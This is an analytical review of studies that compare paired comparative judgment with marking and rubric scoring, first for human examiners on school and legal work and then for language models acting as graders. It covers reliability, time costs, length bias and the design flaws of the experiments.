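Examination boards choose grade boundaries at meetings where senior examiners read scripts with the marks still visible. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, tested how well examiners judge when they cannot see the marks. They gave six history examiners and five physics examiners pairs of A-level scripts whose original marks differed by 2 to 16. For each pair, the examiner graded both scripts and said which was better overall. No examiner saw any script twice. Each examiner had two days to judge 90 pairs, but the history examiners ran out of time, so the study had 413 history pairs and 450 physics pairs.

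The examiners put 66 per cent of the history pairs and 78 per cent of the physics pairs in the same order as the original marks. Their grades matched the original grades for only 39 per cent of the history scripts and just under 25 per cent of the physics scripts.

Guessing raises the scores for comparing more than the scores for grading. Someone who guesses gets half the pairs right, but only a fifth of the grades when choosing from the five pass grades, A to E. A rough correction is to work out how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score the examiners closed. In history, they closed 32 per cent of the gap when comparing and 23 per cent when grading, a much smaller difference than 66 against 39. In physics, they closed 56 per cent when comparing and only 6 per cent when grading.

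Even the corrected figures depend on which scripts the researchers chose. All the scripts had received grades A to C, but the examiners did not know this. Gill and Bramley suggest that some examiners assumed there must be Ds and Es and gave those grades to the weakest scripts. The mark differences between the scripts matter too. In physics, examiners generally did better as the difference grew. In history, they ordered 44 per cent of pairs correctly at a difference of two marks, 75 per cent at four and 60 per cent at twelve, a pattern Gill and Bramley could not explain.

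One physics examiner gave the right grade only 6 per cent of the time, the worst result in either subject, but put 87 per cent of pairs in the right order. When physics examiners gave the wrong grade, it was usually too low, so this examiner was probably severe rather than unable to tell good work from bad. A fairer test would be whether the examiner gave the better script in each pair a higher grade. Severity would cancel out, as it does in a direct comparison, although many pairs would tie.

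The figures are also weak evidence about real grading meetings, where examiners can see the marks, last year's scripts and statistics about the candidates. In *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement*, Novaković and Suto (2010) had three groups of ten examiners in each of two subjects, biology and English, set grade boundaries. Every group used the traditional method, comparison in pairs, and ranking in packs of ten, with a different set of scripts for each method.

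With the traditional method, all three biology groups chose the same mark for one boundary, and two of the three agreed on the other. With pairs, the groups never differed by more than one mark in either subject. Ranking was slightly less consistent, and at one English boundary the groups' results spanned five marks. Novaković and Suto concluded that their study gave no empirical reason to prefer comparison, but warned that the consistency of the traditional method could be artificial, because examiners who receive scripts from a narrow range of marks may settle on the middle.

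### How few comparisons can replace marking

Setting a boundary requires judgments about a few scripts, while marking requires a score for every candidate. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, tried comparison instead of rubric scoring on essays written for two prompts and got results comparable to the rubric scores. They accept that comparison may take longer, but point out that it could reduce the time spent training judges, checking their work and writing a detailed rubric. The English studies count only judging time, so they leave out these possible time savings.

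Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, looked for the smallest number of comparisons that would match ordinary marking. The study, *Marking reliability studies 2017* by Holmes, Black and Morin, used 60 answers to each of three history questions about source material. Between 12 and 15 examiners worked on each question. Each examiner ranked all 60 answers on paper, with six or seven example answers as reference points, and also compared 60 random pairs on a screen. They used a diagram of the qualities that make a good historical answer instead of a mark scheme. Six to eight examiners had already marked the answers in the ordinary way for another study.

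The ranking task tests whether people are better at relative judgments, because it lets us compare one examiner's ranking with one examiner's marks. On average, an examiner's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the principal examiner's ranking, and an examiner's marks correlated at 0.57 with the principal examiner's marks. The average correlation between any two examiners was 0.52 for rankings and 0.53 for marks. So examiners agreed no better when they ranked answers than when they marked them. Most of the examiners who ranked had never marked that paper, which may have lowered the ranking correlations. Those who had marked it agreed somewhat better with the principal examiner, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

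To measure predictive value, Holmes and colleagues used the candidates' marks on the other paper in the same qualification. Across the three questions, the pooled marks, rankings and comparisons all had average correlations of between 0.56 and 0.58 with those marks. For the question from the Pearson board, they then removed comparisons at random to see how many they could do without:

| Method | Correlation with the other paper |
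|---|---|
| One examiner's marks | 0.47 |
| Two examiners' marks, averaged | 0.54 |
| Three examiners' marks, averaged | 0.57 |
| All examiners' marks, averaged | 0.62 |
| About 130 comparisons | 0.48 |
| About 155 comparisons | 0.55 |
| All 705 comparisons | 0.66 |

About 130 comparisons therefore matched single marking, and about 155 matched double marking. Each answer appeared in 4.2 and 5.0 comparisons on average, respectively, far fewer than the twenty researchers usually recommend.

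A comparison of two answers took five minutes on average, or two and a half minutes per answer. At that rate, comparison would need a total of 10.5 minutes per answer to match single marking and 12.5 minutes to match double marking. Holmes and colleagues concluded that comparison takes about as long as single marking and much less time than double marking.

However, they did not measure how long marking took. They assumed it took about as long as ranking. Examiners estimated that ranking had taken them 14.6 hours on average, or about 15 minutes per answer, with individual estimates ranging from 4 to 40 hours. If marking an answer takes 15 minutes, double marking takes 30 and comparison is much quicker, but double marking is quicker if marking an answer takes less than about six minutes.

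The estimate of how many comparisons are needed is also unreliable. Going from 130 to 155 raised the correlation as much as adding a second marker did, which is a large gain for 25 more comparisons. Holmes and colleagues found that the statistical model began to break down below about 150 comparisons, so the 130 that matched single marking were too few for a dependable fit. They advised collecting a fair number of extra comparisons. If each answer appeared ten times instead of five, comparison would take 25 minutes, which removes most of its advantage over double marking even if each mark takes 15 minutes.

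Press coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Staufenberg reported in the *Schools Week* article *New method of exams marking ‘could transform’ teacher workload* that comparison was "significantly" quicker than double marking and just as reliable. The article did not mention that Ofqual had assumed the marking time, but it did quote Paula Goddard of the Chartered Institute of Educational Assessors, who pointed out that nobody had tried the method on a full examination with 10,000 entries.

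### Turning marks into comparisons

Unlike ordinary marking, comparative judgment asks judges to compare scripts, has several judges see each script, and uses a statistical model to remove differences in severity between judges. If the results are better, any of these three features could be the reason. Benton and Gallacher separated the features in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* by treating ordinary marks as if they were comparisons.

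The experiment used the 150 GCSE English essays from Bramley and Vitello's study and the results of its random-pairs exercise. In a separate study, 17 other examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40.

Benton and Gallacher replaced each of the random comparisons with a pseudo-comparison, a result worked out from two marks. For example, if the tenth judge had compared essays 108 and 20, they looked up the marks that the tenth marker had given those two essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They then fitted the same kind of model to the pseudo-comparisons as to the real ones.

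The pseudo-comparisons therefore used the same pairs as the real exercise, gave the same number of results and pooled different people's judgments in the same way. Differences in the markers' severity cancelled out, because both marks in a pair came from the same marker. The main remaining difference was that the markers had marked each essay separately, while the judges had seen the two side by side. If people judge better when they compare, the real comparisons should have had higher predictive value.

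To measure predictive value, Benton and Gallacher used coursework marks for 128 of the pupils and overall English literature results for 121. They also tried scaling the marks by subtracting each marker's average and dividing by that marker's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in how widely markers spread their marks.

| Scores | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
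|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw mark | 1 | 7.0 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One scaled mark | 1 | 7.0 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two raw marks | 2 | 14.0 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two scaled marks | 2 | 14.0 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Pseudo-comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119.0 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The real comparisons did slightly better than the pseudo-comparisons on coursework and slightly worse on literature. They beat a single raw mark on both measures, but scaling that mark removed a third of the advantage on coursework and half of it on literature, and adding a second scaled mark removed the rest. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the advantage comes from the number of judgments and the way the statistical model combines them, not from putting two essays next to each other.

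With 128 pupils, each coursework correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. The differences between methods are more certain than that margin suggests, because all the methods scored the same essays. The study gives good reason to doubt that comparison has a large benefit, but it could not have detected a small one.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. If all the methods measure the same quality, their correlations with coursework should be proportional to the square root of their reliability. The correlations then imply a reliability of about 0.58 for one scaled mark, 0.73 for two and 0.72 for the real comparisons. The last figure matches the SSR of 0.72 that Bramley and Vitello calculated for the random pairs. The adaptive comparisons of the same essays correlated at only 0.512 with coursework, despite their inflated SSR.

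The assumption that the methods measure the same quality is reasonable here. The scale from random comparisons had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. A reliability of 0.72 limits the expected correlation to about 0.85, so the judges are unlikely to have valued much that the markers did not.

The table also shows that converting marks into choices loses information. The pseudo-comparisons drew on about 13 markers per essay but predicted coursework no better than two scaled marks. The average of all 17 marks did much better, at 0.660. In this study, an essay had to appear in nearly seven comparisons to provide as much information as one scaled mark.

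### What can be said for the real comparisons

The markers spent about four times as long on each essay as the judges did. If the judges' quick decisions were as good as those derived from careful marks, comparing essays may be a faster way to make equally good decisions. Benton and Gallacher recognise this and suggest that the simplicity of the task may make it practical to collect so many judgments.

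The judges and markers also differed in experience, but this favoured the real comparisons, because the judges had marked this examination before and the markers had not. The pseudo-comparisons from the markers still matched the real ones.

The coursework and literature results came from marking by other people, so they might favour any method that resembles marking. Researchers at Cambridge later tested this with a different set of essays, using comparison to score the work they were trying to predict. The predictive value of comparative judgment did not change.

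### Why the two studies disagree about time

Benton and Gallacher found that comparison took about as long as triple marking but only had the predictive value of double marking. Ofqual reached nearly the opposite conclusion about time. The two studies used different figures for both sides of the calculation:

| | Ofqual | Benton and Gallacher |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to mark one answer | 15, assumed from ranking | 7, estimated from a questionnaire |
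| Minutes per comparison | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Appearances per answer | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Minutes per answer, double marking | 30 | 14 |
| Minutes per answer, comparison | 12.5 | 23.5 |

Neither study timed the marking. The 17 markers in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* reported spending about 11 minutes on two questions together, and Benton and Gallacher attributed about seven of those minutes to the essay. Splitting the time in strict proportion to the marks available would give the essay eight minutes. Even then, double marking would take 16 minutes, well below 23.5.

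The number of appearances matters more. Ofqual looked for the fewest comparisons that would be sufficient, while Benton and Gallacher used every comparison in the exercise. If five appearances had been enough for the English essays, comparison would have taken about nine minutes per essay and easily beaten double marking. If the history answers had needed 13.4 appearances, comparison would have taken about 34 minutes and done worse than double marking, even with Ofqual's long marking time. So the disagreement is mostly about how many comparisons are enough. Settling it requires a study that measures predictive value at several numbers of comparisons and records marking times.

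### Three quick marks against ten comparisons

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) used 450 GCSE English essays from 2019, in three sets of 150 with the same distribution of marks. Fifteen experienced markers compared essays in pairs and ranked essays in packs of ten. Ten of them also used a new method called levels-only marking.

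In levels-only marking, a marker chooses a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, and adds the two. The level descriptions come from the full mark scheme, but the marker skips the step of choosing an exact mark within each level, which examiners find slow and difficult. The method is therefore a faster form of absolute rating with a rubric. It is similar to an earlier proposal by Benton and Gallacher to have several examiners give each essay a quick score from 1 to 10 and then scale the scores.

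The fourth method was ordinary marking by one person. Walland and Benton took those marks from the original examination and estimated the time from the marking software's records. For the other three methods, software timed the markers as they worked. Each method had its own set of essays so that nobody could work faster by remembering an essay they had seen while using another method. Walland and Benton tested how well each method's results predicted the pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam paper, and recalculated the results for different numbers of judgments.

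| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 8.9 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 6.3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 7.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 6 | 11.0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
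| Pairs | 10 | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 34.1 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 22.9 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Three levels-only marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted the second essay significantly better, with a correlation of 0.71. Comparison in pairs reached the same correlation with ten appearances per essay, but took almost twice as long, at 304 hours of judging for 1,000 essays instead of 157. Pairs also gave the highest correlation, 0.74, but that took 16 appearances per essay and 487 hours.

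The differences in predictive value between pairs, packs and levels-only marking were not statistically significant, partly because each method was used on different essays. The sets of essays also differed to begin with. The ordinary marks for the essays used in packs correlated at only 0.60 with the second essay, which may help explain why ranking did so poorly. The differences in time are much clearer, since a pair took 3.65 minutes and a levels-only mark took 3.13, with standard errors of about five seconds or less.

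Ranking in packs also shows why the reliability column can mislead. The method has the highest reliability, 0.92, but the lowest predictive value of the three new methods at their maximum number of judgments. Ranking ten essays once produces 45 pairwise results, which are not independent because they all come from one examiner's ordering. Holmes and colleagues cite Bramley's view that this inflates reliability. Walland and Benton themselves warn that the reliability figures for pairs and packs are not statistically comparable with those for levels-only marking.

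The results support Ofqual on single marking. The ordinary marks for the essays used in pairs had a correlation of 0.64 with the second essay, and comparison would reach the same correlation if each essay appeared in about five pairs. That takes about nine minutes per essay, as long as marking it once. Walland and Benton add that the reliability of comparison would then be poor, between 0.38 and 0.58.

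They did not test ordinary double marking, but its correlation can be roughly estimated. A second levels-only mark raised the correlation by 0.06. If a second ordinary mark did the same, double marking would reach about 0.70, which comparison reached when each essay had appeared about nine times. At that level, comparison would take about 16 minutes per essay and double marking about 18. This advantage for comparison is smaller than Ofqual reported, but the result is more favorable to comparison than Benton and Gallacher's.

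Much of the time in ordinary marking goes into detail that adds little. Levels-only marking omits this detail and still records roughly how good an essay is, which complicates the choice between comparing and rating. Studies that test paired comparison only against full marking attribute the benefit of omitting this detail to comparison, although a quick rating omits it too.

### How quickly people compare essays

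The case for comparison would be much stronger if each comparison took only half a minute. The software company No More Marking says 20 to 30 seconds is normal. Its *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* gives the example of a class of 30 pupils, which needs 300 comparisons taking two and a half hours, half as long as ordinary marking. At the 3.65 minutes per comparison that Walland and Benton measured, the same work would take more than 18 hours.

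Benton and Gallacher had already examined a similar claim, that a comparison takes 23 seconds. Two essays from their study total about 1,000 words, so a judge would have to read almost 3,000 words a minute to compare them that quickly, which they considered impossible. They suggested that the essays behind the claim might have been much shorter, or that the judges might have remembered them from an earlier reading. Their own judges took 3.5 minutes per pair, close to the time a good reader needs to read both essays on a screen.

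Some examiners work much faster than others. In Walland and Benton's study, one examiner's median time was 38 seconds per pair and another's was nearly six and a half minutes, although all were told to work at their usual pace. The fastest examiner can hardly have read every essay in full. None of the English trials compared judges told to hurry with judges told to take their time, so they do not show how much accuracy judges lose by skimming. Benton and Gallacher named this as a question for further research.

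### Sentiment words and translations

Outside schools, some studies have found that comparison works better than rating, particularly for short items. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative words and short phrases were. In best-worst scaling, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the most positive and the most negative. With the same total number of responses, best-worst scaling gave more reliable results than a rating scale.

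Two methods can collect the same number of responses but differ in how much information they yield and how much work they require. Someone who picks the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible pairs, but has to read all four. This takes little effort when each item is a word or two, but much more when each is a 500-word essay.

Machine translation evaluation has moved both toward and away from comparison. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluates translation systems every year. Its organisers used to have people rank several translations of the same sentence, but in 2017 they made direct scores from 0 to 100 the main method. They standardised each person's scores to remove differences in severity, much as Benton and Gallacher scaled their markers' marks.

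The 2025 study *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, which involved Google researchers, returned to showing people two translations side by side. Annotators agreed with one another more than when they marked the errors in one translation at a time. But every method produced a stable ranking of the translation systems, so comparison mainly made judgments of individual translations more consistent. Two translations of one sentence are easier to compare than two essays because they are short and should mean the same thing, so a reader can focus on the words that differ.

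## Experiments that set comparison against scoring by language models

In the experiments on examiners, comparison had little advantage over quick marking. The closest equivalent for language models is JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026. Lawyers and models assessed answers to the same 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them with rubrics and by comparing them in pairs. Comparison recovered the intended order better than scoring did, for the lawyers and for all eight models. But the better answers were nearly always longer, and the models had a rubric only when scoring, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from comparing.

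### How JudgmentBench works

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and another is to draft questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. Responses gain points for content, structure and style, and lose points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

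Researchers who study examinations can check scores against a pupil's other results. Legal documents rarely allow such a check, since a strong brief can lose when the facts are against it. Yang and colleagues therefore built the differences in quality into the answers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, following instructions to make it "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. A method does well if it ranks the three levels in that order.

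Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three against the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. Lawyers switched method from one task to the next, and nobody used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, so about 17 lawyers assessed each task by each method.

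With three answers, comparing every pair took three judgments, and so did scoring each answer, which makes this a fairer test than most. The judge still has to read two answers to make a comparison but only one to give a score.

### The lawyers' results

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
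| Median minutes per judgment | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The first row shows pseudo-comparisons derived from rubric scores, with a tie counting as half a win. Each lawyer scored all three answers to a task, so how harshly a lawyer scored could not change the order of the answers. Benton and Gallacher found almost no difference between real comparisons and pseudo-comparisons of essays, but here the real comparisons did better by 12.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

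The difference looks far larger in the rank correlations in the second row, partly because Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgments on each task before checking the order. Combining judgments magnifies small differences in accuracy. If 17 lawyers each pick the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority will pick it about 93 per cent of the time. If each is right 54.2 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 64 per cent of the time, so the gap grows from 13 points to nearly 30.

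The actual results were similar. The combined choices put two levels in the right order 91 per cent of the time on average, while averaged rubric scores did so 57 per cent of the time.

The rank correlation then widens the gap further. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing averages zero, so being right 57 per cent of the time gives a correlation of only 0.150. It is also coarse with only three levels to order. Without ties, the correlation for a single task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

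The 0.908 is therefore what a panel of about 17 lawyers can achieve, and 66.9 per cent is the more useful figure for anyone with a single judge.

Adding lawyers improves the combined result of comparison as long as each lawyer favours the intended order on average, but it improves rubric scores only if the rubric itself favours that order, and these rubrics barely did. Yang and colleagues found that, on individual criteria, answers at different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one 14.1 per cent of the time and fewer 10.5 per cent of the time. In five rubrics they examined closely, most criteria concerned completeness, only one of the six qualities that the instructions varied.

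More experienced lawyers also agreed less with the intended order. Those with at least twenty years in practice chose the intended winner in 55.7 per cent of pairs, compared with about 74 per cent for those with seven years or less. The groups are small, but one possible explanation is that senior lawyers value something other than what the instructions to Claude produced.

### When the weaker answer is longer

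In the original pairs, the higher-level answer was the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. A preference for longer answers would therefore have raised the lawyers' accuracy, though they cannot have chosen by length alone, because they were right only 66.9 per cent of the time.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from a pair the lawyer had already judged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new version had about 2,600.

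The excellent answer had won 70.3 per cent of these comparisons. Against the longer rivals, it won 43.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part Q, which stays the same when the lengths are reversed, and a part L, which changes sign:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing is associated with length, though the share could be anywhere from about 44 to 94 per cent.

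The calculation does not show that lawyers were biased, because a model that has to write 2,600 words may include more useful analysis and produce a better answer than it did in 1,400. The calculation also assumes that extra length helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other.

With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57.0 per cent of the time, close to the 54.2 per cent that rubrics achieved on the original answers. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody scored the longer answers with a rubric, so the rubric figure might have fallen too. Still, the lawyers' results are consistent with comparison having only a small advantage once length no longer indicates which answer is better.

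The lawyers' speed is further evidence of this. They took less than two minutes to compare two legal documents that often differed in length by hundreds of words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Lawyers who took longer than the median put 70.8 per cent of pairs in the intended order, compared with 64.9 per cent for the faster half.

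### The same tasks with eight models

Yang and colleagues then had language models do the same work. The table shows the share of pairs that five of the models put in the intended order.

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

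The other three, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2, also did better when comparing than when scoring. Comparison generally helped the models more than it helped the lawyers, and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order much more often than the lawyers did.

A program that always chose the answer with more words would have scored 99.3 per cent, so Claude Opus 4.8's result does not show that it judges legal work better than lawyers. Yang and colleagues ran the length test only with lawyers, so nobody knows how far the models' figures would have fallen on it.

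Accuracy on these answers may partly measure attention to length and layout. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the intended order more often than GPT-5.4, although it is the smaller model. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The three judges come in the same order for accuracy in the table.

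A model can agree with the lawyers without recovering the intended order. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's orderings and the lawyers' was 0.375 by comparison and 0.200 by rubric. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.611 by comparison and 0.242 by rubric. The rubric correlations were unlikely to be high because the lawyers' own rubric orderings were close to random.

The instructions had raised or lowered all six qualities together, which seldom happens in real writing. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 judge another 1,500 pairs, in which each answer was stronger in some qualities than in others. Comparison still did better, putting 58 per cent of the pairs in the intended order, while rubrics put 45 per cent in that order.

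The way they chose the levels was also somewhat circular. Before the experiment, they had GPT-5.4 compare answers in pairs to check that the levels were distinguishable. It preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67. They did not also require the levels to be distinguishable by rubric, so the check may have favoured differences that are easier to detect by comparing answers in pairs.

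### What deductions did to GPT-5.4's scores

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guesses, with a rank correlation of −0.250 with the intended order. This was because it deducted more points from better answers. It awarded intermediate answers an average of 9.4 points, good ones 9.9 and excellent ones 10.3, which matches the intended order, but it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3.

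Yang and colleagues recalculated the results without deductions. The table gives the share of tasks in which the combined judgments put two levels in the intended order.

| Judge and method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparison | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Lawyers, rubric | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Lawyers, rubric without deductions | 63% | 53% | 63% |
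| GPT-5.4, comparison | 87% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric without deductions | 73% | 57% | 83% |

Without deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores were right 71 per cent of the time on average, the same as its comparisons. The lawyers' rubric scores hardly improved, so deductions do not explain the gap between their scores and their comparisons.

The recalculation helps explain the scores more than it supports removing deductions from the rubric. A longer answer has more room for faults, and the rubric takes points off for each one. If GPT-5.4 found real faults, it was right to mark the excellent answers down, because they were not as good as Yang and colleagues intended. A rubric without deductions also rewards an answer for covering more material, which longer answers usually do.

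Yang and colleagues limit their result to "the supplied rubrics". Other rubrics might do better, and researchers can test them on the answers that the team has released.

### Essay scoring

Essays allow a test on real pupils' work, with human marks to check against. Most of these studies measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It squares the distance between scores, so one large disagreement lowers kappa more than several small ones.

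Severe marking also lowers kappa. Suppose human markers give five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model ranks the essays in the same order as the markers, but kappa is only 0.5. Adding two marks to every score would raise it to 1 without improving the model's judgment. Comparison already includes a similar correction, because researchers stretch the fitted scale to cover the range of marks. Comparison can therefore produce a higher kappa than direct scoring even if the model orders the essays equally well both ways.

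Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, made an early test of comparison against scoring, using models that are now long out of date. They took essays from ASAP, a collection from a Kaggle data science competition, and tested about 30 at a time to limit the cost of the comparisons. GPT-4's average agreement with human markers was 0.567 when it scored essays with a rubric and 0.674 when it compared them. The corresponding figure for the human markers was 0.734.

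Nearly all the gain came from the set of essays by younger pupils, where agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.61. On the set by older pupils, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. The rubric for the younger pupils averaged 66 words for each trait, such as organisation or style, and the rubric for the older pupils averaged 543.

Comparison might therefore help most where the rubric gives little guidance, but the stretching of the scale may be a better explanation. When Kim and Jo had GPT-4 write two fuller versions of the short rubric, its scoring barely improved, with results of 0.403 for the short rubric and 0.400 and 0.435 for the fuller ones. Kim and Jo had also picked similar numbers of essays at each mark where they could, so a scale that covered the whole range was likely to fit their sample well.

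Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, ran a larger test with five models. They used all eight sets of ASAP essays and TOEFL11, a collection of essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The models had the rubric both when they compared essays and when they scored them. In one baseline, the models were simply asked for a score. In a stronger one, they scored several traits separately, and these scores were combined. The table shows the average kappa for three of the models.

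| Model and essays | Direct score | Separate traits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASAP | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o, TOEFL11 | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAP | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOEFL11 | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| Mistral-7B, ASAP | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B, TOEFL11 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |

Comparison beat both baselines in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Mistral-7B on TOEFL11, where the model changed about half its answers when the essays swapped places.

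These are large gains, but the direct scores were a weak baseline. On TOEFL11, GPT-4o's kappa more than doubled when it scored traits separately, without any comparison. The best comparison result on ASAP, 0.670, was well below the 0.792 of a system trained on marked essays from the same set.

Comparison also used many more calls to the model than direct scoring. Shibata and Miyamura sampled 5,000 pairs and asked about each in both orders, which took 10,000 calls. Direct scoring takes one call per essay, and there were about 1,300 test essays in ASAP and 1,100 in TOEFL11. Even if the 10,000 calls covered a whole dataset, comparison used at least seven times as many. Asking in both orders instead of one raised GPT-4o's kappa on ASAP only from 0.649 to 0.653.

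Shibata and Miyamura did try GPT-4o with fewer pairs, and they report high agreement with as few as 50 or 100 pairs. Comparison would then need few judgments, but the high agreement may be due to the way they turned choices into scores. They used RankNet, a neural network that predicts each essay's score from a numerical representation of its text, so it can learn about one essay from the results of similar essays. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the comparison results, and it did worse than RankNet at every number of pairs. A fair control would train the same network on 50 or 100 direct scores.

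In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to mark the grammar, vocabulary and syntax of 3,911 essays by people learning English. In some versions, they first trained it to pick the better of two essays. They used the human marks to decide which essay was better, so the comparisons added no information to the marks.

The researchers compared eight versions that turned marks into pairs with a baseline model trained on the marks alone. The best version for each trait improved kappa by only 0.002 to 0.006. Of the 24 averages, eight for each trait, 20 were below the baseline. Gains this small could easily be luck when researchers pick the best of eight versions after seeing the results.

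### Law exams with a rubric for both methods

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model graded law school exams with a detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93. The study also tested comparison, using GPT-5 and 205 student scripts from four exams, according to a review by Nagl (2026), *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. When GPT-5 compared scripts in pairs with the professor's rubric, it matched the professor's grades no better than when it graded one script at a time with the same rubric.

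This is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found, and the rubric is a plausible reason. In JudgmentBench, the models received the rubric for scoring, while the prompt for comparison only asked which answer better satisfied the task, so the two methods also differed in their criteria. On the law exams, both methods used the same criteria, and the advantage disappeared.

The contents of a prompt can matter that much. In GradeLegal, a study of German law exams that Nagl also reviews, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

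But the law exams may have favoured rubrics as much as JudgmentBench favoured comparison. The professor supplied both the rubric and the grades, so a model that followed the rubric closely had an advantage whichever method it used. Nagl argues that JudgmentBench favoured comparison because its answers differed in overall quality, which the model was prompted to vary. Real answers differ in which legal issues they discuss, and rubrics are good at recording those differences.

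Nagl concludes that comparison suits rankings of AI systems better than it suits exams, because a choice between two scripts doesn't give a student reasons or a grade that would still be valid in another year. This would be a good reason to prefer rubrics for exams even if comparison ordered scripts more accurately.

### The missing like-for-like test

None of these studies isolates the effect of comparing. JudgmentBench comes closest, since it required equal numbers of judgments and its main measure turned rubric scores into pseudo-comparisons. But its models had different criteria for the two methods, and they judged answers whose length nearly always revealed the intended winner. Shibata and Miyamura provided a rubric for both methods but used far more model calls for comparison than for scoring.

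JudgmentBench also lacks a third condition, in which the model gives each answer one overall score without a rubric. Without that condition, nobody can tell whether the models did better because they saw two answers together or because they no longer had to check a list of criteria. Examiners' levels-only marks did as well as their comparisons in Walland and Benton's experiment, and a model's quick overall scores might do as well as its comparisons.

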